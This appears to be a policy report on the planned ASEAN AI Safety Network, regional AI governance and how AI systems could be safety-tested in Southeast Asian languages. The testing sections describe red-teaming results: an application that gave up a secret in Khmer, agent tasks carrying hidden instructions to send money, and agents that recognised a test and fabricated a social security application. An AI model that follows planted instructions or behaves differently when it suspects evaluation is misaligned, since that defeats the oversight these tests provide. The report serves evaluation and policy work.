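Brunei's guide suggests that organisations consider having an internal or external agency assess the risks. Cambodia could hire one of Singapore's accredited testing firms, but the firm would still need Khmer-speaking doctors, and the ministry would need someone able to judge the quality of the firm's report. A testing service shared between countries could reduce the cost, but the ministry would still need that person.

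### How much regional guidance helps

Brunei is the strongest evidence that ASEAN's texts are a useful start. It had no AI governance policy in early 2024 and published a guide about fourteen months after the ASEAN Guide. Its regulator argued that aligning with the regional guide would help AI systems work across borders and make organisations more credible (The Star's *Brunei develops guideline for AI governance, ethics* (2025)). Cambodia's draft ethics guideline follows both the ASEAN Guide and UNESCO's recommendation. A ministry in Timor-Leste could translate the ASEAN Guide's Annex A questionnaire into Tetum in a few weeks, much faster than it could write its own.

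The argument against ASEAN's guidance is that much of it assumes people and offices that these states don't have. ASEAN recommends independent testing and common practices for incident reporting, but Laos has few independent testers and no obvious office to receive a report about a chatbot. In 2024 ASEAN itself identified a need for guidance on increasing the capacity to manage generative AI's risks, but while such guidance can describe the skills an organisation needs, it doesn't provide the money to hire people who have them.

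*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing the guidance into law for high-risk systems, but this would not by itself solve the shortage of specialists. It also calls for independent oversight bodies with enforcement powers, which Timor-Leste would have trouble staffing. The paper's proposals to support countries with low readiness and share auditing tools suit these states better.

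Brunei's success is also a limited precedent, because the country is rich, its population is online, and AITI existed long before the guide. Even AITI has put off writing sector-specific guides until AI use is more mature. AITI adapted a text quickly, but that does not show that Brunei's banks and hospitals are following it. For Laos and Timor-Leste, the most usable parts of ASEAN's guidance are probably the definitions, the questions for suppliers and the rule that a named person must be responsible. The chapters on testing will be of little use to them until they have people who can carry out the tests.

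### Myanmar

Myanmar's problem is political as well as technical. Within weeks of the 2021 coup, the army suspended legal protections against warrantless searches and surveillance. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2025 restricts virtual private networks, which many people use to get around censorship. Greater AI expertise could help the government make hospitals safer, but it could also help the police find government critics.

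Who should speak for Myanmar is also disputed. Opponents of the coup formed a rival National Unity Government in 2021, and armed groups hold large areas. The army organised elections in December 2025 and January 2026, but the party that won in 2020 could not take part because the authorities had dissolved it. In October 2021 ASEAN began excluding the army chief from summits and accepting only a non-political representative, but officials from Myanmar's ministries have continued to attend many lower-level meetings.

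ASEAN AI Safe could follow that practice and admit technical officials. This would maintain contact with Myanmar, but the officials would answer to the same authorities. Inviting academics instead might not avoid this problem, because the state runs most universities and many of the lecturers who opposed the coup have lost their posts. Leaving Myanmar's seat empty would avoid giving the authorities recognition, but more than 50 million people would be unrepresented in the work. Inviting the rival government to send someone would be the hardest option for the other members to accept, because they are committed to non-interference.

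Whoever attends for Myanmar, the other members can decide what to share based on what the country's army could do with it. Published guides, general warnings about scams and medical test questions in Burmese carry little risk. The members should withhold details of unpatched security flaws, methods of defeating safeguards and the names of people who report incidents.

Some material is useful but risky to share. A collection of Burmese posts labelled for hate speech could help a platform remove incitement against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. With different labels, the same method could pick out posts that criticise the army. Information about scams is also sensitive, because militias allied with the army have protected scam compounds near the Thai border. An investigator's description of how a bank detects AI-generated voices could reach the people who make those voices.

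ASEAN can be cautious about Myanmar's officials and still help its people. Thailand has a large Burmese-speaking population. Burmese doctors and translators living abroad could write and mark test questions without involving any ministry in Naypyidaw, and hospitals inside Myanmar could use the published results.

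## The ASEAN AI Safety Network: what has been agreed

ASEAN's leaders adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network (the Declaration) at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The network might give ministries with no AI specialists the outside help they need to check suppliers' claims. The Declaration gives the network broad functions but leaves ministers to decide how it will operate and who will pay for it. Malaysia has since announced that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened.

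### Malaysia's proposal

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the network one of its Priority Economic Deliverables, the economic projects a chair wants to complete during its year. It presented the idea to the other digital ministers in Bangkok that January. Ministers endorsed the initiative there, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a release from MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency. A few days after the presentation, The Star's *Malaysia seeks to lead Asean digital space* (2025) reported that Malaysia would lead work on a declaration.

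The Bangkok declaration of the same month includes safety among WG-AI's wider responsibilities. Ministers have not yet explained publicly how WG-AI, an existing committee, will divide safety work with the new network they backed.

MYCentre4IR, a Malaysian technology policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, carried out the feasibility study. Its head is also the chief executive of MyDIGITAL, according to GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. The study therefore came from the government that had proposed the network and would later host it. A sponsor can reasonably do the preparatory work, but other members could not treat the study as an independent opinion on whether the region needed another body. They would also have wanted an estimate of staff and running costs, but none appears to be public.

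Among outside researchers' proposals, ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) suggested building the network in three phases. In August 2025, Kao told a conference in Malaysia that ASEAN was drafting the Declaration under Malaysian leadership. Leaders adopted it on schedule in October.

Nine months from proposal to adoption is fast for ASEAN. Governments with doubts probably had little reason to block the Declaration, because it is voluntary and leaves funding to be decided later.

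### The functions and who must carry them out

In the opening lines of the Declaration (ASEAN, 2025), leaders reaffirm their interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks". The risks they had in mind include misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity among members, according to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups working on digital policy.

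The table sets out the tasks that CADE describes. The examples are invented.

| Task | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge and promote good practice | A Thai hospital passes on its list of test questions | Nobody named |
| Coordinate research and cooperation between disciplines | Two universities divide up work on Lao and Burmese | Nobody named |
| Build capacity | Procurement officers take a course on questioning suppliers | Nobody named |
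| Guide policy and support national and regional safeguards | Experts draft a rule on medical chatbots that ministries can adapt | Nobody named |
| Work with outside governments, companies, academics and civil society | Japan pays for a joint workshop | Nobody named |
| Define the operating framework and a sustainable way to fund the network | Ministers approve a budget and a list of duties | Ministers |
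| Coordinate the next steps and submit a formal proposal | Officials write a paper for the ministers' yearly meeting | Malaysia |

Only the last two tasks have a named actor, and both concern setting up the network. They have some force because the ASEAN Charter requires ministers to implement leaders' decisions. If Malaysia never submitted a proposal, the other members could point to a specific promise it had broken. No government has made a similarly specific promise to do the network's work once it opens, such as sharing test questions.

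The network is voluntary and non-binding. Suppose Laos's technology ministry asks the network to help test the chatbot in the Vientiane hospital. Singapore could send a specialist and Thailand could share its test questions, but neither would have to. The supplier would not have to give the specialist access to the underlying model. If the chatbot did badly on the test, the hospital could keep using it unless Lao law prohibited that.

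A voluntary network can still be useful. Singapore already publishes testing tools that other countries can use, and some members might share more if a request came through a common office. Governments can also take part without worrying that a test result will lead to a regional ruling against them. But help depends on the goodwill of the few members with specialists, and those members' own ministries need the specialists too.

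#### Who can take part

Membership seems to be open to every ASEAN state, although Timor-Leste's initial status is uncertain. It joined ASEAN on the day that leaders adopted the Declaration, and Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists only the ten older members as implementers. The list may be out of date, and there is no obvious reason for a voluntary network to exclude Timor-Leste.

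The Declaration also refers several times to groups outside government. In a passage quoted by CADE, leaders call for collaboration with "civil society, academia and industry stakeholders", as well as other ASEAN bodies and dialogue partners (outside states and bodies with formal ties to ASEAN). CADE concludes that civil society is formally a partner in the network's governance, but the quoted passage calls only for collaboration, which need not include a vote, a seat or a right to see documents. Still, even an invitation to contribute would be an improvement, because IMDA's list of key contributors to the 2024 Guide had no consumer or human rights groups.

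### How it fits with ADGSOM and WG-AI

CADE describes the network as support for existing bodies, mainly ADGSOM and WG-AI. It would bring together expertise that both could use and would not replace either.

Digital ministers kept this arrangement when they met in Hanoi in January 2026. In a joint statement published by ASEAN, they described ADGSOM as the lead body on AI matters and said members were committed to making the network operational "in alignment and complementarity with WG-AI".

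The difficulty is that WG-AI already does much of what the network is supposed to do, such as building capacity and working with industry. If Microsoft offered to train officials in testing chatbots, or Japan offered to fund research on Khmer, the offer could go to either body.

A sensible division would leave policy with WG-AI and give the network technical work that a committee of national officials cannot do between meetings. That would also suit Singapore, which chairs the working group, and Malaysia, which will host the network. But it would work only if the network had technical staff. Without them, the network would mostly hold the same kind of meetings as WG-AI, probably with many of the same officials.

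### Evaluations, incidents and severe risks

CADE does not list evaluations among the network's functions, and does not mention access to models, reports of AI incidents, or severe risks such as biological weapons and loss of human control. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists similar aims: best practices, collaboration between disciplines, partnerships, capacity building, research, and work with outside partners.

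The Declaration may still cover these subjects, because the two summaries are short and could have left out a clause on testing. They are better evidence of what the Declaration emphasizes. Both would almost certainly have mentioned a regional laboratory or an incident reporting system if leaders had created one. Digital Policy Alert files the Declaration under "design and testing standards", but this is the tracker's own category and does not show that leaders agreed on any tests.

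Some of the functions are broad enough to include this work. The network could test whether safeguards work as part of supporting them, and circulate descriptions of incidents as part of sharing knowledge. A model that helped someone make a weapon would also be a cross-border danger. Members would therefore probably not need a new declaration to start evaluations, but they would need ministers to include the work in the operating framework, assign someone to do it and fund it.

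Ministers already knew these subjects from the Expanded Guide. Few of that guide's recommendations are assigned to a specific body, so the operating framework would be a convenient place to assign some of them.

### What ministers have said the network is for

Gobind, the Malaysian minister leading the work, has described the network's purpose in different ways. In January 2025, according to The Star, he presented it as a platform for AI safety research that would also promote responsible development and adoption by government and business. A year later he described it without mentioning research, saying it would strengthen cooperation on "capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures", as quoted in Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

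One press statement is weak evidence of the network's priorities, particularly as research coordination is among the functions that CADE lists. But whether the network emphasises research or regulatory preparedness affects whom it should hire. A small office could handle regulatory preparedness reasonably well with a handful of lawyers and officials who can, for example, explain to Cambodia how Vietnam wrote its incident rules. It would struggle to do research, which requires scientists with computing power and access to models.

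Kao has been more ambitious. The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* reports that he said in August 2025 that the network was in line with "global calls for an international network to tackle AI safety risks". He also said that it would support the Roadmap, which contains very little about safety testing. These are quite different jobs, since the first would involve working with safety institutes abroad on dangers from advanced systems, and the second would involve helping governments write strategies and train civil servants.

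Neither Gobind nor Kao promised in these remarks that the network would test particular models, obtain access from developers or receive incident reports. Its name is therefore the main reason to expect it to work like Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

### The Hanoi meeting and the secretariat

Malaysia was supposed to bring a formal proposal to the ministers' meeting in January 2026. On 17 January, the day after the meeting closed, Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia had been talking about a headquarters there since the October summit. Bernama's report of the announcement contains no opening date, budget or number of staff.

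Gobind also said that ministers had endorsed the Declaration. This added little, since their leaders had already adopted it. The network needed two things from ministers, approval of an operating framework and a source of funds.

In their joint statement, the ministers committed to making the network operational but did not mention any such approval, Kuala Lumpur, a budget or Malaysia's proposal. They may have approved a proposal without publishing it, or they may have agreed on the host and postponed the rest. The second explanation fits better with what Kao said at the same meetings. According to ASEAN's account of the session with Japan, he described the network as one "that will be established this year". However, ministers also called it "newly established" in a passage on their work plan with the World Bank. Both descriptions are defensible because the network had a founding document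 by then, but only Kao's makes clear that there was more to do.

Plans for the network also include a Governing Council, which would presumably supervise the secretariat. Ministers did not mention it in the joint statement, and its membership and powers do not appear to be public. If each government sends its WG-AI official, the council will add little to that group's work. A council that included doctors, engineers or consumer groups could question the secretariat's technical work, but governments might then be less willing to give it authority over money.

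The network's funding is just as uncertain. In Hanoi, ministers welcomed revised terms for ASEAN's fund for digital projects, now called the ASEAN Digital Fund, and endorsed 17 projects for 2026. They did not say in their statement whether the network could use the fund. Even if it can, a one-year project grant is a poor way to employ specialists, who would want to know whether they would still have jobs the following year.

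#### Partners before an office

Outside partners began planning to work with the network before it had an office. The World Bank's 2026 work plan with ASEAN includes collaboration with WG-AI and the network. A joint statement by ASEAN and Japanese ministers, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, makes the network part of their cooperation on AI safety. South Korea's plans are less specific, but ministers said they hoped to work more closely with it on AI safety.

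This interest could bring in money and expertise while the members are still discussing a budget, but it could also let donors set the programme. If Japan offers to pay for a course and nobody offers to pay for test questions in Lao, the secretariat will probably run the course. An agreed list of priorities would make it easier to turn down or redirect such offers.

### Promised dates and what happened

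| When and by whom | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Kao | Leaders endorse the network in October | They adopted the Declaration on 26 October |
| August 2025, The Sun's report of Kao's remarks | Initial rollout by early 2026 | No rollout announced |
| Late 2025, Malaysia's plan | Formal proposal to ministers in January 2026 | Ministers committed themselves to making the network operational; no approved proposal published |
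| Late 2025, Malaysia's plan | Headquarters in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026 | Gobind confirmed the location on 17 January; no opening announced |
| January 2026, Kao | Network established in 2026 | No announcement by early December |

At an AI conference in China in July 2026, Secretary-General Kao called the Declaration "a crucial step" and again said he expected the network to be formally established within the year (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). The early 2026 date had passed by then, and he still spoke of the network's establishment as a future event nine months after leaders had agreed to it.

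ASEAN completed the political steps on time but not the practical ones. It can act quickly when a new body needs only existing officials. WG-AI, for example, was set up within weeks of the ministers' decision. A secretariat is harder because it requires leasing offices, hiring staff and agreeing on who can dismiss them. Until members settle the funding, Malaysia would have to pay for the offices and staff itself or wait.

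The change of chair may also have slowed the work. In 2026 the Philippines had 19 economic deliverables of its own. In the chair's statement of the May summit in Cebu, ASEAN (2026) presented AI under the year's key deliverables as a tool for small firms and health services, and did not list the safety network there. The leaders also noted plans for an ASEAN maritime centre in the Philippines. A chair naturally promotes the institution it will host, but a project that takes longer than a year depends on its original sponsor to keep pushing for it. Malaysia still leads work on the network but can no longer set the summit's agenda.

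### Whether the network has opened

As of early December 2026, neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced that the secretariat is open, and no director, staff count or budget appears to be public. A few Malaysian officials could be working on the network without publicity, but the lack of public information suggests that hospitals and ministries have no functioning regional office to approach for help.

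At the November summits in Manila, Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). This is evidence of Malaysia's continued interest in regional AI governance, but not of progress on the secretariat.

The delay affects the Digital Masterplan 2030, which relies on the network and whose three-year first phase ends in 2028. If the office opens in 2027, it will have missed at least the first year of that phase. A delay of some months would otherwise matter little if members were using the time to agree on a good operating framework.

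The digital ministers' meeting in Brunei in January 2027 is the next obvious opportunity to approve a framework and a budget, a year after the meeting where Malaysia's proposal was supposed to be presented.

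## What the network would need in order to test AI systems

If the digital ministers add testing to the network's work in January, they will have to decide which kind they want. Testing could mean checking the chatbot in the Vientiane hospital, comparing how several models behave in Lao, or finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. A team that can do one of these may be of little use for another. The table gives rough requirements for each. In it, "frontier models" means the most capable models at the time.

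| | Applications in use | Models in regional languages and settings | Severe risks of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A tester, native speakers and someone who knows the field, such as a doctor | Writers and graders in each language, an engineer and a statistician | Biologists, chemists and cybersecurity specialists |
| Computing power | A laptop, if the supplier runs the model | Paid use of commercial models; a server with a few AI chips for models that testers can download | Much more, especially for long tests of agents |
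| Model access | Permission from the hospital or bank | Ordinary public access is usually enough | Access before release, ideally to a version without safeguards |
| Security | Keep real patients' records out of the test | Keep some questions secret from developers | Vetted staff and isolated computers, because results could help an attacker |
| Who in the region can do it now | Singapore's accredited firms; ministries can run small tests | AI Singapore and some Thai groups, but not in every language | Nobody alone; Singapore is closest |

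Application testing is the easiest kind of testing to buy. AIDX Tech, one of the five firms that Singapore accredited, has about 10,000 test cases in its database (정, 2026, *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'*). The firm's chief executive argues that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service.

AI Singapore probably has the strongest team for language testing. This national research programme builds the SEA-LION models and maintains SEA-HELM, a set of tests covering seven Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that the programme trained its latest models on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, and running a test takes far less computing power than training. Cost also varies by language. The Nvidia model that the team adapted splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION system did. Developers usually charge by the token, so a Lao test can cost several times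 what its length would suggest.

### The joint testing exercises

Singapore is the only ASEAN state in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members also include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, a pilot on one model, in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a proof of concept.

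In February 2025, the institutes ran a second exercise, testing the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Malay was the only one native to Southeast Asia. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards). Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than 10 to 15%. In Malay, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

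The third exercise, the latest the network has reported, tested agents in nine languages, none of them native to Southeast Asia. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks per language involving fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

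Those figures also count mishandled harmless tasks as failures, so they make the agents look more dangerous than they were. In English, the agents mishandled about 30% of the harmless tasks. A hospital would want to know about both problems but would fix them differently.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its summary, *International joint testing exercise*, that British, European and Australian teams ran a separate set of hacking tests. They let an agent make ten attempts at each task and use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Singapore, which has the region's best-equipped institute, led the work on fraud and data leaks but did not run the hacking tests. A new office in Kuala Lumpur should therefore not expect to start with hacking tests.

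### Red teaming in the region's languages

Singapore has covered more of the region's languages in its own red-teaming challenges. In late 2024, people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including SEA-LION and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and more than 300 others took part online (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*). In the next challenge, held in January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to make simulated applications leak protected information.

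IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who tried to extract a secret from the same application in English and Khmer. In English, this took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the application revealed the secret as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words. This is one anecdote, and someone who has already broken the English version knows what to ask for in Khmer. But GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were generally far more secure in English than in the region's languages.

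The challenge also brought organisations from across the region together to work on testing. Each country had a partner institute, among them the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, Laos's technology ministry and the University of Computer Studies in Yangon. WG-AI sent observers. ASEAN AI Safe could begin with these partners instead of asking eleven governments to nominate new ones.

### Benchmarks for Southeast Asia

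Red teaming finds weaknesses but does not measure how common they are. Testers need a fixed set of prompts to measure this, and researchers have published several such sets for the region since 2025.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 safeguard models, the filters that try to block harmful requests and answers. Native speakers wrote or checked all 21,640 samples, which are in English and seven regional languages. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for how well it caught harmful text without raising false alarms. The average score was five or six points lower in the regional languages than in English.

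The gap was much larger for requests involving local taboos. The filters scored about 36 points lower on these than on general prompts, in English as well as in the regional languages. Translating every request into English before filtering it would not solve the problem, because the filters handle local culture poorly as well as local languages. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since this measure tends to fall when a set contains fewer clearly harmful items, and the taboo set had many borderline ones.

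*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng et al., 2026) tested 24 models with 1,954 malicious Thai prompts. Attacks that drew on Thai culture succeeded more often than general attacks in Thai. The public release omits 65 prompts about the monarchy to comply with Thai regulations. Other countries' rules could create similar gaps in a regional set of prompts, which would prevent testers abroad from repeating the whole test.

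*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, of which Indonesia is the only ASEAN member. In Indonesian, attacks built around local circumstances succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96.7% against Mistral Large 3. The average success rate across ten leading models varied much less by country, from 34.5% in the United States to 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. A ministry choosing a chatbot may therefore learn more from a comparison of models than from a general warning about its language. The comparison has to be recent, because developers have already replaced several of the models in this one.

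Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Some resisted attacks only because they gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. A model that cannot understand a request for a scam script will not understand a patient describing a stroke either, so testers should count such replies separately from refusals.

Khmer and Lao still lack a safety benchmark that native speakers have written or checked. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for the region, leaves both languages out, citing a lack of benchmarks. *SEALGuard* (2025) includes them, but it used Google Translate to turn English prompts into nine regional languages, for a total of 296,040 prompts. Money may not be the main obstacle, since Tasawong and colleagues paid $18 an hour and still found no qualified annotators for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Timor-Leste.

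### Why translated tests mislead

A fluently translated prompt can still fail to test what it was meant to test. In the second joint exercise, Canadian graders assessed the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. One prompt was about infringing the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was no longer a failure.

Translating English test prompts also misses harms specific to other countries. Choi and colleagues give the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. Translated American prompts about scams would not cover it. When testing agents, testers also have to translate the tools as well as the task. If a customer's name changes in the task but not in the simulated bank's records, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

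There is still a good case for translating some prompts, because it is cheap and lets testers compare the same question across languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a method for preserving what each question is meant to test, and applies it to seven English collections in 11 languages. A regional benchmark could follow the Thai one, in which 48.1% of the prompts are translations corrected by Thai speakers and the rest are new or come from Thai sources. Testers could use translated prompts to check whether a model is weaker in Burmese than in English, and local prompts to check whether it can handle problems specific to Myanmar.

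### Why AI graders mislead

Testers often use another language model to grade answers, as they did in Singapore's assurance pilot. In the second joint exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six languages, and Malay was not one of them. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the grader often accepted because of the warning. Agents were harder to grade, and the two AI graders in the third exercise disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, these graders were more lenient than people.

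People make mistakes too, and some tasks were ambiguous, but an AI grader's mistakes can all go in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of prompts, and the grader misses 30% of the failures and wrongly marks 5% of the good answers as failures. It will report a failure rate of 8.25%, and more than half of the failures it reports will be false alarms. Using a million prompts instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

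A grader that works in one language may also fail in another. Choi and colleagues checked theirs against people in seven countries, not including Indonesia, and found 82.9% agreement on the jailbreak tests. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that only 33 of 650 papers mentioning AI graders covered multilingual work or low-resource languages. Many of the 33 trusted the grader too readily, and most used only one. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that testers should validate the grader and its instructions separately for each language.

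High accuracy isn't enough to validate an AI grader. Ukarapol and colleagues trained a small, cheap grader for Thai that was 84.4% accurate. But 79.5% of the answers in their data were safe, so a program that called every answer safe would have done almost as well. They also measured accuracy by agreement with GPT-4.1, which is itself an AI grader.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES's first guide to good practice, recommends comparing automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample. ASEAN's testers could adopt that advice directly. The guide does not cover red teaming, the particular problems of testing agents or how to build new tests, so they would need other help to write a Khmer benchmark.

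### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a regional service wants to estimate how often a model fails in each of eight languages. It expects a failure rate of about 5% and wants the estimate to be within one percentage point of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here n is the number of prompts, p is the expected failure rate, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a failure rate of 5% and a margin of error of one percentage point, n is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 prompts per language. Testing in eight languages would require about 14,600 graded answers.

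If a person takes two minutes to grade an answer, this is about 487 hours of work. At the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid, it costs roughly $8,800, or twice that if two people grade each answer. A regional service could afford this once, but the result applies to one version of one model. Testing ten models every three months would produce 584,000 answers a year and require about eleven full-time graders, even with one grader per answer.

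The service could avoid most of this work by accepting less precision. The margin of error is squared in the formula, so allowing two percentage points instead of one cuts the number of prompts to a quarter, or 457 per language. That would be enough to distinguish a model that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 15%, which is often all a hospital needs to know before buying. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to start with a light test and be clear about which decision the result will inform.

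The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If writers produce 365 scenarios and word each one five ways, they have 1,825 prompts, but a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the set provides only as much information as about 608 independent prompts, and the margin of error grows from 1 point to 1.7. A language service should therefore spend more on people who can think of new situations than on software that rephrases old ones.

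The number of prompts needed also depends on the expected failure rate. If that rate is 20%, the same one-point margin would need 6,147 prompts per language. The agent exercise had 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 46% in one language had a margin of about eight points either way. Seah and colleagues rightly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

AI graders can reduce the cost if people check their work. In the earlier example, the grader would mark about 151 of 1,825 answers as failures. People could review all of those, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader missed. They would have to repeat the check in every language.

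### Getting access to a model

A hospital can let testers use its own chatbot, unless its contract forbids this. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model for language testing, but the developer can change the model during a test or close an account that sends thousands of harmful prompts. Testers can avoid both problems by using models they can download.

The network would need a developer's consent to test a model before release. No ASEAN member appears to have a law that requires a foreign company to let a regional team test its models. Vietnam's officials can demand technical documents, but a company's own documents are a poor substitute for testing the model.

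Singapore has begun to negotiate access for itself. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft on ways to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). This came amid concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. In October Anthropic signed its own memorandum and pledged technical exchanges with Singapore's government to evaluate the company's models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

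Both agreements are with Singapore, not ASEAN, and such memoranda are seldom enforceable. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to give the same access to a new office that answers to eleven governments, including Myanmar's military authorities. ASEAN members have more influence as customers. If several health ministries agreed to buy only chatbots that a regional team had tested in their languages, suppliers would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

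#### Models that notice the test

Even full access does not guarantee a realistic result. In the third joint exercise, one agent invented personal details and used them to apply for an American social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly". It apparently treated the situation as a simulation. Seah and colleagues found at least seven such cases in English across the two agents. Newer frontier models often recognise when they are being tested.

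This can distort a score in either direction, and a larger sample would not correct it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. The agent with the false application may have looked less safe than it is, if it would have refused a request it believed was real.

More realistic tests help. Some of the simulated tools in the exercise rejected commands that work on the real websites, which gave the agents a clue that they were being tested. Application testers have an advantage because they can send questions a few at a time, through the same screen and in the same words that patients use. Hospitals can also review a sample of real conversations after launch, with names removed, to see whether the chatbot behaves as it did in the test.

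### Who should do the testing

ASEAN could build a central laboratory, divide testing among national teams or rely on the results of foreign institutes. Each option suits some kinds of tests better than others.

| | Applications in use | Regional languages and settings | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory | Too far from most hospitals and banks | Consistent methods, but must hire in every language | One secure site, but expensive and slow to build |
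| National teams | Know the users and the local rules | Have the native speakers, but may grade differently | Most have no specialists |
| Foreign institutes | Seldom know the product | Have tested few of the region's languages | Best available, though ASEAN cannot check the results |

The main attraction of a central laboratory is that developers would deal with only one organisation. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as Singapore's institute and Malaysia's planned one. A laboratory in Kuala Lumpur would also have to find Lao-speaking graders, who mostly live elsewhere.

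The joint exercises show that institutes can divide the work. For the tests on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the agents on Moonshot and wrote instructions for graders. Other institutes translated the tasks into their own languages and graded the answers, while France and Kenya contributed new tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English grades. Grading was still inconsistent because some graders forced a pass or fail on unclear cases that others left unmarked. ASEAN would have a harder time than these institutes did, because several of its members have no testing team.

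Relying on foreign test results costs least, and it is the only realistic choice for now when testing for weapons and serious hacking risks. But the published reports on the joint exercises don't identify which model got which score. That is reasonable when the aim is to improve testing methods, but a ministry in Phnom Penh can't use a result for "Model A" to choose a supplier.

The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. National teams would write and grade questions in their own languages, and a small central team would run the software, keep some questions secret and recheck a sample of the grades. Hospitals and banks would test their own applications or hire an accredited firm. Singapore could pass on what it learns about severe risks from NAAIMES and from developers, as far as its agreements allow.

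A sensible first project would be a benchmark of medical prompts in Khmer and Lao, with 457 in each language. If two people graded each answer, testing one chatbot would take about 30 hours of grading per language. Cambodia's digital academy and Laos's technology ministry have already worked with Singapore on red teaming, so the project could start before the network has a laboratory.

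## What the network would need in order to share information

An AI safety test in one ASEAN country helps the others only if someone shares the results with them. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X, because people were using it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The three governments acted within a week, but each negotiated its own terms for restoring access.

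### The Grok restrictions

Indonesia acted first. Its communications ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and ordered Grok blocked on 10 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The ministry based the order on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to contain or spread prohibited material, and told X to explain itself. Officials had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photos of Indonesian residents (Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026)).

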